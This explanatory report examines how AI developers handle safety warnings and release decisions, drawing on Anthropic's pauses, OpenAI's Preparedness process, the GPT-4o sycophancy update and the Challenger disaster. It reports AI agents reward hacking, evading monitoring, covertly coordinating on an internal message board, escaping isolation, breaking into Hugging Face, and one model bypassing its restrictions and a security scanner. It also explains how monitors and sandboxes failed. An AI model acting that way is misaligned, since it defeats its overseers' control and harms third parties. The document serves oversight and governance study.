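Deadlines came up less than half as often as engineering cost, although the two overlap, since a team with more engineers can do more before the same date. Who owned a risk also came up more often than deadlines. One team depended on another team's tool, which had a vulnerability in its code. Fixing it was "not a priority for them", so the first team had to look for a workaround. As in the launch example, but on a smaller scale, the team that could have fixed the fault bore little of the harm.

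Some developers had the motivation but lacked a good remedy. Fifteen made their agents more predictable by restricting them to set actions or responses, and seven required a person to approve certain steps. But one developer said, "The more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is." Seventeen worried that the safeguards were inconsistent, partly because many of them also relied on language models.

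Some developers gave a risk higher priority because nobody fully understood how to reduce it, and lower priority when the remedy looked easy. This does not fit a simple explanation based on incentives, since a team that only wanted to save effort would probably have done the reverse.

Lee and colleagues studied a single company and recruited people who had already worked on these risks, so typical developers may pay less attention to the risks than the participants did. Three of the researchers who coded the interviews were IBM employees at the time, though they discussed the coding with colleagues who were not. The products were ordinary business tools. The study is good evidence that safeguards compete with other work, but weaker evidence about what a frontier developer does when the possible harm is catastrophic.

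### A launch date and a computing budget at OpenAI

The best-known public dispute about a testing deadline concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Three people, speaking anonymously for fear of retaliation, told The Washington Post that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks because OpenAI's leaders had already set a launch date in May. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

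According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, the testing took just one week. "We basically failed at the process," one source said. Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokeswoman, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. An unnamed representative of the Preparedness team said staff had completed all the tests on a compressed schedule, which was "just not the best way to do it".

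These accounts conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's denial fits the claim that every planned test took place, while the critics were complaining about the conditions of testing. A team can run every test in a week and still have no time to follow up an odd result. The reports don't show that the tests missed a catastrophic risk or that a longer schedule would have changed the decision. GPT-4o was later criticized for excessive flattery, but that came from an update in 2025.

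Whether the launch date is set before safety testing ends matters more than how many days the testing gets. Once a company has set a date and sent out invitations, everyone can see what it would lose by delaying, while the harm a delay might prevent is still a guess. A tester who asks for another week has to justify a definite loss with findings they don't have yet. OpenAI did move a date, however, when it postponed GPT-4o's voice features to the autumn because safety tests were still under way.

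Fortune (2024) reported that Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, often had to settle arguments between safety-minded researchers and the commercial team.

The other complaint from 2024 was about computing power. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on preventing long-term disasters from advanced AI, until both left in May. Leike then wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*. OpenAI disbanded the team and said it would spread its work across the company.

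Days later, Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) reported, from unnamed sources, that the company had never delivered the computing power it had promised for this work. Quartz's summary of the report added that OpenAI had not made clear whether it meant 20% each year for four years or 5% each year for four years. Bob McGrew, then vice-president of research, repeatedly declined the team's requests for more chips than its budget allowed. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz.

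A research team that gives up computing time is set back immediately, while the benefit of a safety experiment may come years later and go to somebody else. If the person who approves extra chips is also responsible for research, as McGrew's title suggests, the safety team is asking that person for chips their other teams also want. But chips were probably scarce for everyone, and no public figures show how many requests from other teams OpenAI turned down. Leike's complaint is a first-hand account of his own team's experience, and he then joined a competitor, Anthropic.

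Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike that they were not sure when the company would reach its safety bar for releases, and that it was "ok if that pushes out release timelines". They accepted delay in principle but did not specify which team would answer for a missed date.

### Anthropic's pauses and reassignments in 2026

*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic published on 31 August 2026, describes several occasions on which the company stopped or moved work for the sake of safety or security. A month earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during tests.

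| When in 2026 | What Anthropic stopped or moved | The reason it gives |
|---|---|---|
| February | It undid three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview | The model was learning to earn rewards without doing the task |
| April | It froze changes to its training environments for about a month | Faulty environments were appearing faster than staff could deal with them |
| April to early summer | It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new features | Its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences |
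| After the July incidents | It paused external cyber evaluations, and higher-risk training environments for several weeks | It needed better monitoring and stronger sandboxes |

A training environment is a set of automatically scored tasks from which a model learns by trial and error. If the scoring has a loophole, the model may learn to cheat. During the April freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults and returned each to use only after someone had fixed it.

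The largest shift of staff began about three months before the July incidents that made it news. Anthropic's own post dates the reassignment of engineers to early April, and Fortune (2026) also says that it began that month. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions the reassigned engineers directly after the pauses that followed the incidents, so it is easy to misread the whole list as a reaction to those incidents.

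Anthropic also reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about an environment as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The security work had also overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations, where the July incidents took place. The account comes entirely from the company, though it includes unflattering details.

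### Changed incentives or changed estimates

Some of these measures did change incentives for a time, because the people who could end a delay were also held up by it. Each reassigned team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, so an engineer who missed building features had a reason to finish the security work. Owners of training environments were in a similar position, because a repaired environment had to pass a new review before it could go back into a training run.

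However, most teams had met their criteria by early summer, and Anthropic mentions no change to pay, promotion or product teams' targets. The public evidence does not show whether a product manager there now bears more of a possible harm than in March.

The launch example suggests another explanation. A company may stop work because it now thinks the risk is higher, even if no team's limit has changed. If a new model raised the chance of harm from 1% to 25%, the product team in the example would oppose the launch too, even though its share of the blame would still be small. Anthropic's reasons for the April effort fit this explanation. Anthropic says that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and that the company's own use of agents had outgrown its controls. It acted on these new estimates of danger before the July incidents.

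Much of the harm that the April effort addressed would also have fallen on Anthropic. A developer loses heavily if somebody steals its model's weights, and customers value reliability and privacy. A model that cheats in training is more dangerous and also a worse product. Moving 150 engineers was expensive, but it is weaker evidence of how much the company would give up to protect people who will never be its customers.

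That summer, according to Fortune, OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts safety and security staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour by a model, and automatically pauses the work if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Because the pause is automatic, a safety researcher no longer has to persuade someone to stop a run, and a research team that wants to continue has a reason to help find out what happened. The time limit could also pressure staff to close alerts quickly, and they might dismiss valid ones, as Anthropic's reviewers did.

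OpenAI also kept many workloads for Astra, its next model, on hold until it could move them to more secure systems, and it gave safety and alignment work priority in the move. This put safety researchers near the front of a queue for computing resources, which is unusual, but the priority lasts only until the move is complete.

Whether such measures last will depend partly on competitors. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the company's pause in August and argued that developers should take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which quoted her, cautioned that market pressure would partly determine how long the efforts lasted. Anthropic treats slowing down within one company and across the industry as separate problems, and says the second needs coordination between companies and governments.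 The problems differ because a better split of credit and blame can stop a product team from launching too early, but it cannot help when a rival's release means the whole company would lose by waiting.

A pause after an incident is weak evidence that a developer's incentives have changed. Postponing a launch because of a poor test result would be stronger evidence, if no incident was in the news and a competitor was about to release a similar model. It would also help if developers published the targets they use to judge product managers, because outsiders could then see whether a harmful launch counts against those managers.

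## From test results to a release decision

A company that divides credit and blame perfectly can still approve a dangerous model, because the person who approves a release sees very little of the evidence. Testing a frontier model can produce thousands of transcripts, and an executive may read two pages about them. The outcome then depends on who writes those pages, who can object to them and who has the authority to decide. OpenAI has published more about this than Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

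### Who recommends, who decides and who can reverse

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025, describes the company's formal process for getting from test results to a release decision. OpenAI first runs automated evaluations, having decided in advance what score would suggest that a model has reached a capability threshold. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report, with any observations that should affect how people interpret them, and send it to the Safety Advisory Group. The group can conclude that the model has or has not reached the threshold, or ask for slower tests such as attacks by human experts.

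If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It covers the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, the protection against each, how well those protections work, the remaining risk, and any notable gaps in the information. The group then recommends release, asks for more tests of the safeguards, or proposes stricter conditions.

| Who | Part in the decision | Limit |
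|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Reviews both reports and makes a recommendation | Cannot veto a release or hold it up |
| Chief executive, or a person the chief executive names | Decides on release and accepts the remaining risk | The board can overrule the decision |
| Board's Safety and Security Committee | Reviews decisions and can demand reports | Depends on the company's leadership for those reports |
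| Full board | Can reverse a decision or order a different course | The framework does not make its approval a condition of release |

OpenAI states that its leadership can decide without the advisory group, so the group cannot "filibuster". The leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms and can be reappointed. A member who often recommends delay therefore depends for reappointment on the same leadership whose launches they recommended delaying. OpenAI also asks the group to keep its recommendations as targeted and undisruptive as possible while still reducing the risk.

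There is a reasonable case for this design. A group with a veto could block a launch without answering for the consequences, and a chief executive who has to personally accept the remaining risk cannot later blame a committee. But the design relies on the chief executive to weigh all the harm, and on the board to notice if they don't.

The group's membership is also unclear. OpenAI called it a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders in a post introducing the framework. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), published the same month, describes what appears to be the same body as a cross-functional group of "senior company leaders". If product and research leaders belong to it, they can argue over a trade-off with the safety staff before anyone writes a recommendation. If only safety leaders belong, the chief executive hears the product team's case separately,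 and the safety team may never get to answer it. The same report mentions a joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, which reviewed some launches.

OpenAI announced the board committee in May 2024 to oversee major model releases (OpenAI, 2025). In Europe, the directors of its Irish subsidiary also have oversight. A board's power to reverse a decision is only useful if the directors learn about the problem, and they learn most of what they know from the executives they supervise. Employees have a modest check because they can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, except where the information is highly sensitive. The tester who saw Heron escape monitoring whenever it had a web browser could request the summary to find out whether it still mentioned the browser.

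OpenAI extended the process in 2026 with *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, which covers research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news summary of the document, a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or postpone a release. Before a public release, staff also review the monitoring warnings from employees' use of the model.

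The advisory group "may" check the decisions at each stage, but it is unclear who chooses when it does. It makes the final decision on two smaller matters. Under the 2025 framework, it decides whether an ambiguous case falls under the rules. Under the disclosure policy described in November, it decides whether to make an incident public when staff disagree.

The rules behind this route are changing. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached the "Critical" level. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was still rewriting the document in August 2026, and that much of it dates back to 2023. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. The November account still includes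 the advisory group and the board committee, so both seem to have kept their place in the route after the summer.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer shares the decision. Under the version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assessed, this officer and the chief executive receive the capability and safeguards reports, and the officer's duties include approving decisions to train or deploy a model. Before a deployment, the Long-Term Benefit Trust receives the decision, the safeguards report and any feedback from inside or outside the company. The trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and elects some of its directors.

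An officer who can refuse approval has more power than a group that can only advise. The arrangement is weaker if the officer also leads research, because that person may want the model to succeed, though they can follow the technical evidence without having it explained. In October 2024 Anthropic moved the post from its chief technology officer to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer. Version 3 of the policy, in force since February 2026, is built around published risk reports and no longer promises that Anthropic will pause unilaterally if safeguards fall short, so more now depends on the judgement of the people who decide.

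Google DeepMind's framework refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them. An earlier version, from February 2025, gave examples, including an AGI Safety Council and a Responsibility and Safety Council, but did not explain how they would resolve a disagreement. The technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models (2025) describes "assurance evaluations", which a group outside the model's development team runs to inform release decisions. The developers receive only high-level findings, because anyone who saw the test questions could train the model to pass them. This also withholds the detail that an engineer would need to find the fault. An outsider cannot tell from these documents who at Google could stop a release.

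### What the Challenger managers accepted as evidence

The idea of structural secrecy comes from *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and its seven crew members died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket that two rubber O-rings should have sealed. Cold rubber is stiff and seals slowly.

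Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had known about damage to the rings since the second shuttle flight in 1981. The design did not allow for any damage, so they investigated, calculated that a ring could lose more material than this and still seal, and approved the next flight. Vaughan found that this sequence repeated for years. A sign of danger appeared, NASA and Thiokol formally acknowledged it, engineers analysed it, managers formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. Each safe return supported the next approval. She called this the normalisation of deviance, a process in which people come to treat a departure from their own standard as normal.

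On the evening before the launch, with below-freezing temperatures forecast, Thiokol's engineers told NASA by teleconference that they opposed launching with the joints colder than 53°F (12°C). That was the temperature on the coldest previous flight, when soot had got past a ring. NASA's managers pointed out that the same had happened at 75°F (24°C). Roger Boisjoly, who had inspected the joints himself, answered that the soot from the cold flight was much blacker, but he couldn't quantify the difference when the managers asked him to. Under NASA's usual standards, the colour of soot was only an observation, while a calculation counted as engineering evidence. The proposed limit also contradicted Thiokol's own earlier approvals.

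Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, in which one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then withdrew the company's objection to launching. Contractors normally had to show that a flight was safe, but Boisjoly later testified that this time the engineers had to prove that it wasn't. Vaughan agrees that the burden shifted but denies that NASA's managers knowingly broke the rules. In her account, they always challenged contractors' analyses, and a weak case failed whether it was for launching or for waiting. Every gap in the data that night therefore counted in favour of the launch.

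The people who had the final say over the flight never heard about the argument. NASA's reviews passed unresolved problems upwards, and the managers on the call regarded this one as settled at their level, so it went unreported without anyone having to hide it. Over the years, senior officials had received signals that Vaughan describes as mixed (bad news followed by good), weak (one ambiguous fact among many) or routine (so frequent that they stopped alarming anyone).

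The engineers' charts were also incomplete, because they concentrated on flights with damaged rings and left out the undamaged ones. The presidential commission that investigated the accident included them. All four flights with joints at 63°F (17°C) or colder had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F (19°C) or warmer. If the seven damaged flights had been randomly distributed among the 24, the chance of all four of the coldest being damaged would be about one in 300. The commission chose its dividing line after the accident, which makes the pattern look stronger, but NASA and Thiokol already had the data needed for the comparison.

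### How far the comparison goes

An AI developer could easily normalise anomalies, because the obvious way to judge a new model is to compare it with the last one. Suppose the first Heron model strayed outside its assigned task in 1% of tests, and the company accepts each successor if its rate is at most 1.5 times the previous model's. After six successors, the accepted rate can exceed 11%, although nobody approved more than a modest increase at each release.

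A fixed threshold prevents this drift unless the developer changes it. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its required safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to conclude that the change didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It would also have to acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. Even so, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that standards set by reference to competitors could weaken together.

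An experienced tester who thinks a model is behaving strangely, in a way nobody can yet measure, is in much the same position as Boisjoly was with the soot evidence. Executives could demand a number from the tester too.

In other respects, AI developers have an easier task than NASA did. NASA could not repeat a cold launch overnight to settle the argument, but a safety team with enough computing time can run another thousand attempts. A developer can also withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, which NASA could not do with a rocket after launch. Withdrawal does not solve the problem, however, if someone has stolen the model's weights or an agent has already broken into another company. Models also change faster than the shuttle's joint, which stayed much the same for years, long enough for people to get used to its faults. A frontier model may have a successor within months, before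 anyone understands what was wrong with the original.

Vaughan also had sources that no one studying AI developers has. The official investigation took sworn testimony and released a huge archive, which let her reconstruct what each person knew and when.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The closest public parallel to Boisjoly's soot comes from an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains the company's release process in unusual detail.

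OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked helpful on their own. One was a new reward signal, a score the model is trained to raise, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early view was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model went through four kinds of checks before release.

| Check | What it covered | Result | Part in the decision |
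|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat and personality, on prepared questions | Generally good | Supported the launch |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide | OpenAI reports no failure | Could block the launch, but none measured sycophancy |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small group of users | Users seemed to like the model | Supported the launch |
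| Expert testers | How the model felt in long use | Some said it "felt" slightly off | OpenAI considered the warning and launched anyway |

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode.

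Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to let automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers' "vibe checks". The post-mortem suggests several reasons for this. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but nobody had listed it as something for the testers to look for, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. Research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, had not yet become part of the release process. The testers' warning was therefore not labelled as sycophancy or backed by a score, and no rule gave it weight in the decision. OpenAI describes the question it faced as whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", a framing that required the testers to prove that the model was bad.

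The good results were also weaker evidence than they looked. Training had rewarded the model for pleasing users, and the A/B test then measured whether users were pleased, so a sycophantic model would do well on both. In an invented example, one update in twenty is sycophantic, and the A/B test looks good for 90% of sycophantic updates and 70% of the others. A good result then raises the chance of sycophancy slightly, from 5% to about 6%. If testers sense something odd in 60% of sycophantic updates but only 10% of the others, and the two results are otherwise independent, their complaint raises the chance to about 29%. Considering what each check could have detected therefore favours investigating before launch, even though two checks were favourable and only one was unfavourable.

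The advisory group may never have seen the update. OpenAI's framework covers incremental updates mainly when they bring an unexpected jump in capability, and the version published that month had moved persuasion out of the framework. The post-mortem does not record who made the final decision or whether the testers learned the reasons for it.

OpenAI's first statement listed changes to training, system prompts and guardrails. In its post-mortem a few days later, the company also announced changes to how it decides whether to launch a model. It said it would treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also added evaluations for sycophancy, planned an early trial for users who volunteer to give feedback, and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing.

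These changes address the right fault, but they don't settle how much power one tester's objection should have. If ten testers each independently have a 5% chance of disliking a good model, at least one will object to 40% of good models, so a company cannot let every objection stop a launch. It could instead let an objection delay the launch. A tester who says that Heron feels wrong might get two days and a colleague to help turn the feeling into a test, and the launch would wait for the result. A delay would also have suited Boisjoly's case, because his strongest evidence was in records that nobody had yet put together.

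### GPT-6.1 Astra

A warning about a model's behaviour apparently stopped a release in September 2026. OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reuters relayed The Wall Street Journal's report in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

The most obvious difference from the GPT-4o case is that a test can count how often an agent leaves its authorised scope, but not whether a model seems "slightly off". OpenAI staff had also learned that summer to fear this kind of fault. The decision is consistent with the company's 2025 promise to block launches over behaviour, but that doesn't show that the promise caused it.

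Almost nothing is public about the discussion. It is not known how often the model exceeded its scope, who first proposed shelving it, whether the advisory group made a recommendation, whether product staff objected, or whether the board took part. The timing also makes the decision harder to interpret. On 20 September a model in training had reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its isolation, and 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI might therefore have missed an October date whatever the alignment tests showed, and the events of the summer may already have made its executives willing to shelve the model.

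### What the ratings measure

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first released in December 2025, allows a wider comparison. Reviewers at SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, scored twelve developers' published rules against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores below come from the 2026 revision.

| Company | Internal challenge | Central risk function | Board risk committee | Governance overall |
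|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 25% | 49% |
| G42 | 50% | 0% | 10% or less | 38% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 0% | 90% | 35% |
| Microsoft | 10% or less | 0% | 10% or less | 25% |
| NVIDIA | 50% | 50% | 10% or less | 23% |
| Amazon | 10% or less | 0% | 10% or less | 21% |
| Naver | 10% or less | 25% | 90% | 18% |
| xAI | 10% or less | 0% | 10% or less | 16% |
| Meta | 25% | 0% | 10% or less | 15% |
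| Google DeepMind | 10% or less | 0% | 10% or less | 12% |
| Magic | 10% or less | 10% | 10% or less | 10% |
| Cohere | 10% or less | 0% | 10% or less | 7% |

"Internal challenge" means a body that can question management's decisions. A central risk function is a department that coordinates all of a company's risk management. OpenAI and Anthropic scored 75% for reporting risk to senior management and the board, G42 and Amazon 50%, Naver 10%, and xAI and Cohere 0%.

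OpenAI's advisory group scored 90% as an advisory committee but only 50% as a source of challenge, because the leadership can decide without it. A company that matched the best score on each governance criterion would get 75%, while the median was 20%. The reviewers suggest that this gap is widest in governance because the practices already exist in other industries but AI developers haven't adopted them.

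The scores cover only written promises, so Google DeepMind may have strong procedures that it doesn't publish. Anthropic's scores reflect rules it has since replaced. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a broader review, doesn't fill these gaps because it leaves out communication and reporting to keep its scope manageable.

### Three lines of defence

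Several of these criteria draw on the "three lines of defence" model, which banks and other large companies use to divide responsibility for risk. The first line is the people who create the risk and must manage it in their daily work. At an AI developer, these are the research and product teams. The second line, which might be a safety team or central risk department, sets standards for the first line, advises it and challenges it. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board instead of to management.

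Jonas Schuett (2023) argued in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* that the three lines model could help developers find risks that no team covers and give boards better information, though he acknowledged that there is little evidence that it works. SaferAI's reviewers could not tell whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer belongs to the first line or the second, which matters because someone who approves a training run cannot easily also challenge it. Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI, scored zero for internal audit.

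Critics object that more lines mean more hand-offs, and that information can be lost at each one. If a detail such as Heron's web browser has an 80% chance of surviving each summary, the chance that it reaches the board after four summaries is 0.8⁴, or 41%. People in the first line may also take less care if they expect the second to catch their mistakes. Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in *Changing Banking for Good* (2013), its report on the failures of British banks, that the three lines had blurred responsibility and created a false sense of security. It also concluded that risk and audit staff had lacked the standing to challenge the people who made the money.

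A detail is more likely to get through if separate reporting lines don't rely on each other's summaries. If a second chain of four people starts from the raw transcripts and makes its mistakes independently, the chance that at least one chain delivers the detail rises from 41% to 65%. An auditor who can open any transcript and question the tester gives the detail another route, but one who reads only the safety team's report adds a hand-off to the existing chain.

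OpenAI is now trying something like this with outsiders. In November 2026 it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors can get access to checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the engineers responsible for the work. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover conversations with employees, disputes and publication. ITPro mentions no power to stop a release, so the assessors' influence will depend on whether the company's leaders, or the public, read what they write before a model is released.

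## Warnings raised while models are being trained and tested

A release has a date, a set of reports and someone who must approve it, but a warning that comes up in the middle of a training run or a test usually has none of these. Whoever notices the problem has to judge whether it matters and find the right person to tell while the run continues. The most detailed public record of such a warning is OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack in July 2026. Some employees saw signs of trouble more than six weeks before the attack.

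### From 26 May to 20 July

OpenAI published its technical report on the attack on 26 August 2026. In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release and running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant most of the agents in this work to operate separately. In mid-May, some of them began leaving notes for each other in Artifactory, an internal service that OpenAI had provided for agents to install software packages. The notes grew into an improvised message board.

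Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, along with cases of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. OpenAI does not name the team, and it is not publicly known how the team classified what it saw, whom it told, or whether it had the authority to stop the run. The model that later led the attack was partly trained while the message board existed. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind that model and found that serious cases of unauthorised communication had risen sharply as training went on. Stopping the run early might therefore have changed the model as well as the company's response.

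On 27 June a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual network activity. The on-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other parts of the network. They treated this as test activity and advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI does not specify who had the authority to decide. Agents had gained administrator-level control of Artifactory the day before, but responders found evidence of that only a week later.

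Late on 4 July, heavy use by the agents made Artifactory unavailable. While restoring it on 5 July, responders noticed suspicious activity and opened a security incident. They now classified the problem as a break-in affecting one service. They took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and rebuilt it with the known weakness closed. The message board and what it implied were "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post that accompanied the report, the rebuild also happened to erase the board. The cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, but OpenAI does not say who approved the restart.

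On 8 July, agents got back onto the internet and set up a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimated that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run them on these evaluations.

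Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI, then treating itself as a possible victim, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July another security alert led OpenAI's staff back to ExploitGym, and they began stopping the evaluation. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in. OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible for the break-in and said so publicly on 21 July.

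### Why the warning did not travel

OpenAI's report shows that some staff knew about the message board on 26 May and 27 June, but that the leaders handling the July incident were not aware of its existence or importance. The report does not explain why. OpenAI limited it to technical lessons and said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

OpenAI wrote in the report that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the accompanying post, it changed "could" to "should", which is closer to admitting a mistake. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) was blunter and said the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

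The point about hindsight is partly fair. OpenAI reconstructed what had happened by searching millions of past runs for behaviour it now knew was important. In May, an agent's note asking for a missing file could have seemed odd but unimportant. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote in a post quoted by WIRED that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". But that argument applies less to 27 June. The on-call staff had already identified the message board, and they did not need to know about Hugging Face to see that agents meant to work separately were communicating.

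WIRED asked why employees who knew about the board had apparently not told Stuckey and the other executives responsible for security. An OpenAI spokesperson repeated the point about hindsight. Jake Williams of the security firm Hunter Strategy asked why OpenAI had not watched the tests more closely if it had signs that agents were attacking Artifactory. WIRED also questioned the delay of about a day between the outage and the alert. According to OpenAI's timeline, responders discovered the suspicious activity while restoring the service, so they may first have treated the outage as an ordinary technical fault.

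The best-supported explanation is that the warning fitted no team's usual category. OpenAI acknowledges that agents' behaviour does not always fit its existing types of safety or security incident. Researchers are used to reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task as intended, so a researcher who saw an agent asking others for a file might have worried about a spoiled test result. A security engineer who saw suspicious network traffic from a hacking test might have considered it normal for such a test. Both judgements would have been reasonable within each person's own team, but neither would have prompted a call to the other team. If this inference is right, it is a clear case of structural secrecy.

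Unclear authority may also have contributed. The on-call staff "advised" that the run could continue, which suggests that someone else had the authority to decide, or that nobody was sure who did. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who can pause such work, though the existing rule may already have been fairly clear. Staffing may have been a factor too, since 27 June was a Saturday and the outage fell on the Independence Day weekend, but OpenAI does not mention it as a cause.

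A less charitable explanation is that people understood the warning and did not want to interrupt the work. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped, and attributes this to a culture that put growth and speed before safety. The public evidence suggests that the leaders missed the signs in July. It is less clear whether the on-call staff, who examined the signs in June and judged that the test could go on, recognised what they meant and ignored them.

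No court has tested these allegations. *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that a spokesperson told CBS News the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI developer had found. According to the complaint, OpenAI also admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint's introduction does not date these cases, but if many came before July, staff may have begun to see them as normal.

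The independent investigation is strong evidence of how the agents behaved, but it cannot settle the matter because it does not cover what employees told each other in May and June. Wijk and colleagues, two of them from METR and one from the research organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. They had more than a thousand complete transcripts and took no payment from the company. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their findings, but they said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted in the text. They did not see OpenAI's report before it was published.

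The most useful evidence would be the messages employees sent on those two dates. If the team in May reported the internet access to a security manager who never replied, OpenAI had a problem with authority or workload. If the team only mentioned it in a research channel as an amusing failure, the problem was how the team classified the incident.

### A deployment that OpenAI did pause

OpenAI responded differently to another model around the same time. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) appeared on 20 July, the day staff linked the company's agents to the Hugging Face attack. It describes a model trained to work on its own for very long periods, which OpenAI had made available for limited internal use under monitoring.

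This model often kept trying when earlier models would have stopped and gone back to the user. In one test, it was told to post its results only to Slack, but it spent an hour getting round its restrictions and then posted them to a public page. In another case, it worked around a security scanner while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions. OpenAI's evaluations before the deployment had not caught this kind of behaviour.

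OpenAI paused access. It built new evaluations from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions over longer periods, and added a monitor that evaluates the whole sequence of actions rather than each one separately. The monitor can pause a session and prompt the user to check it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access.

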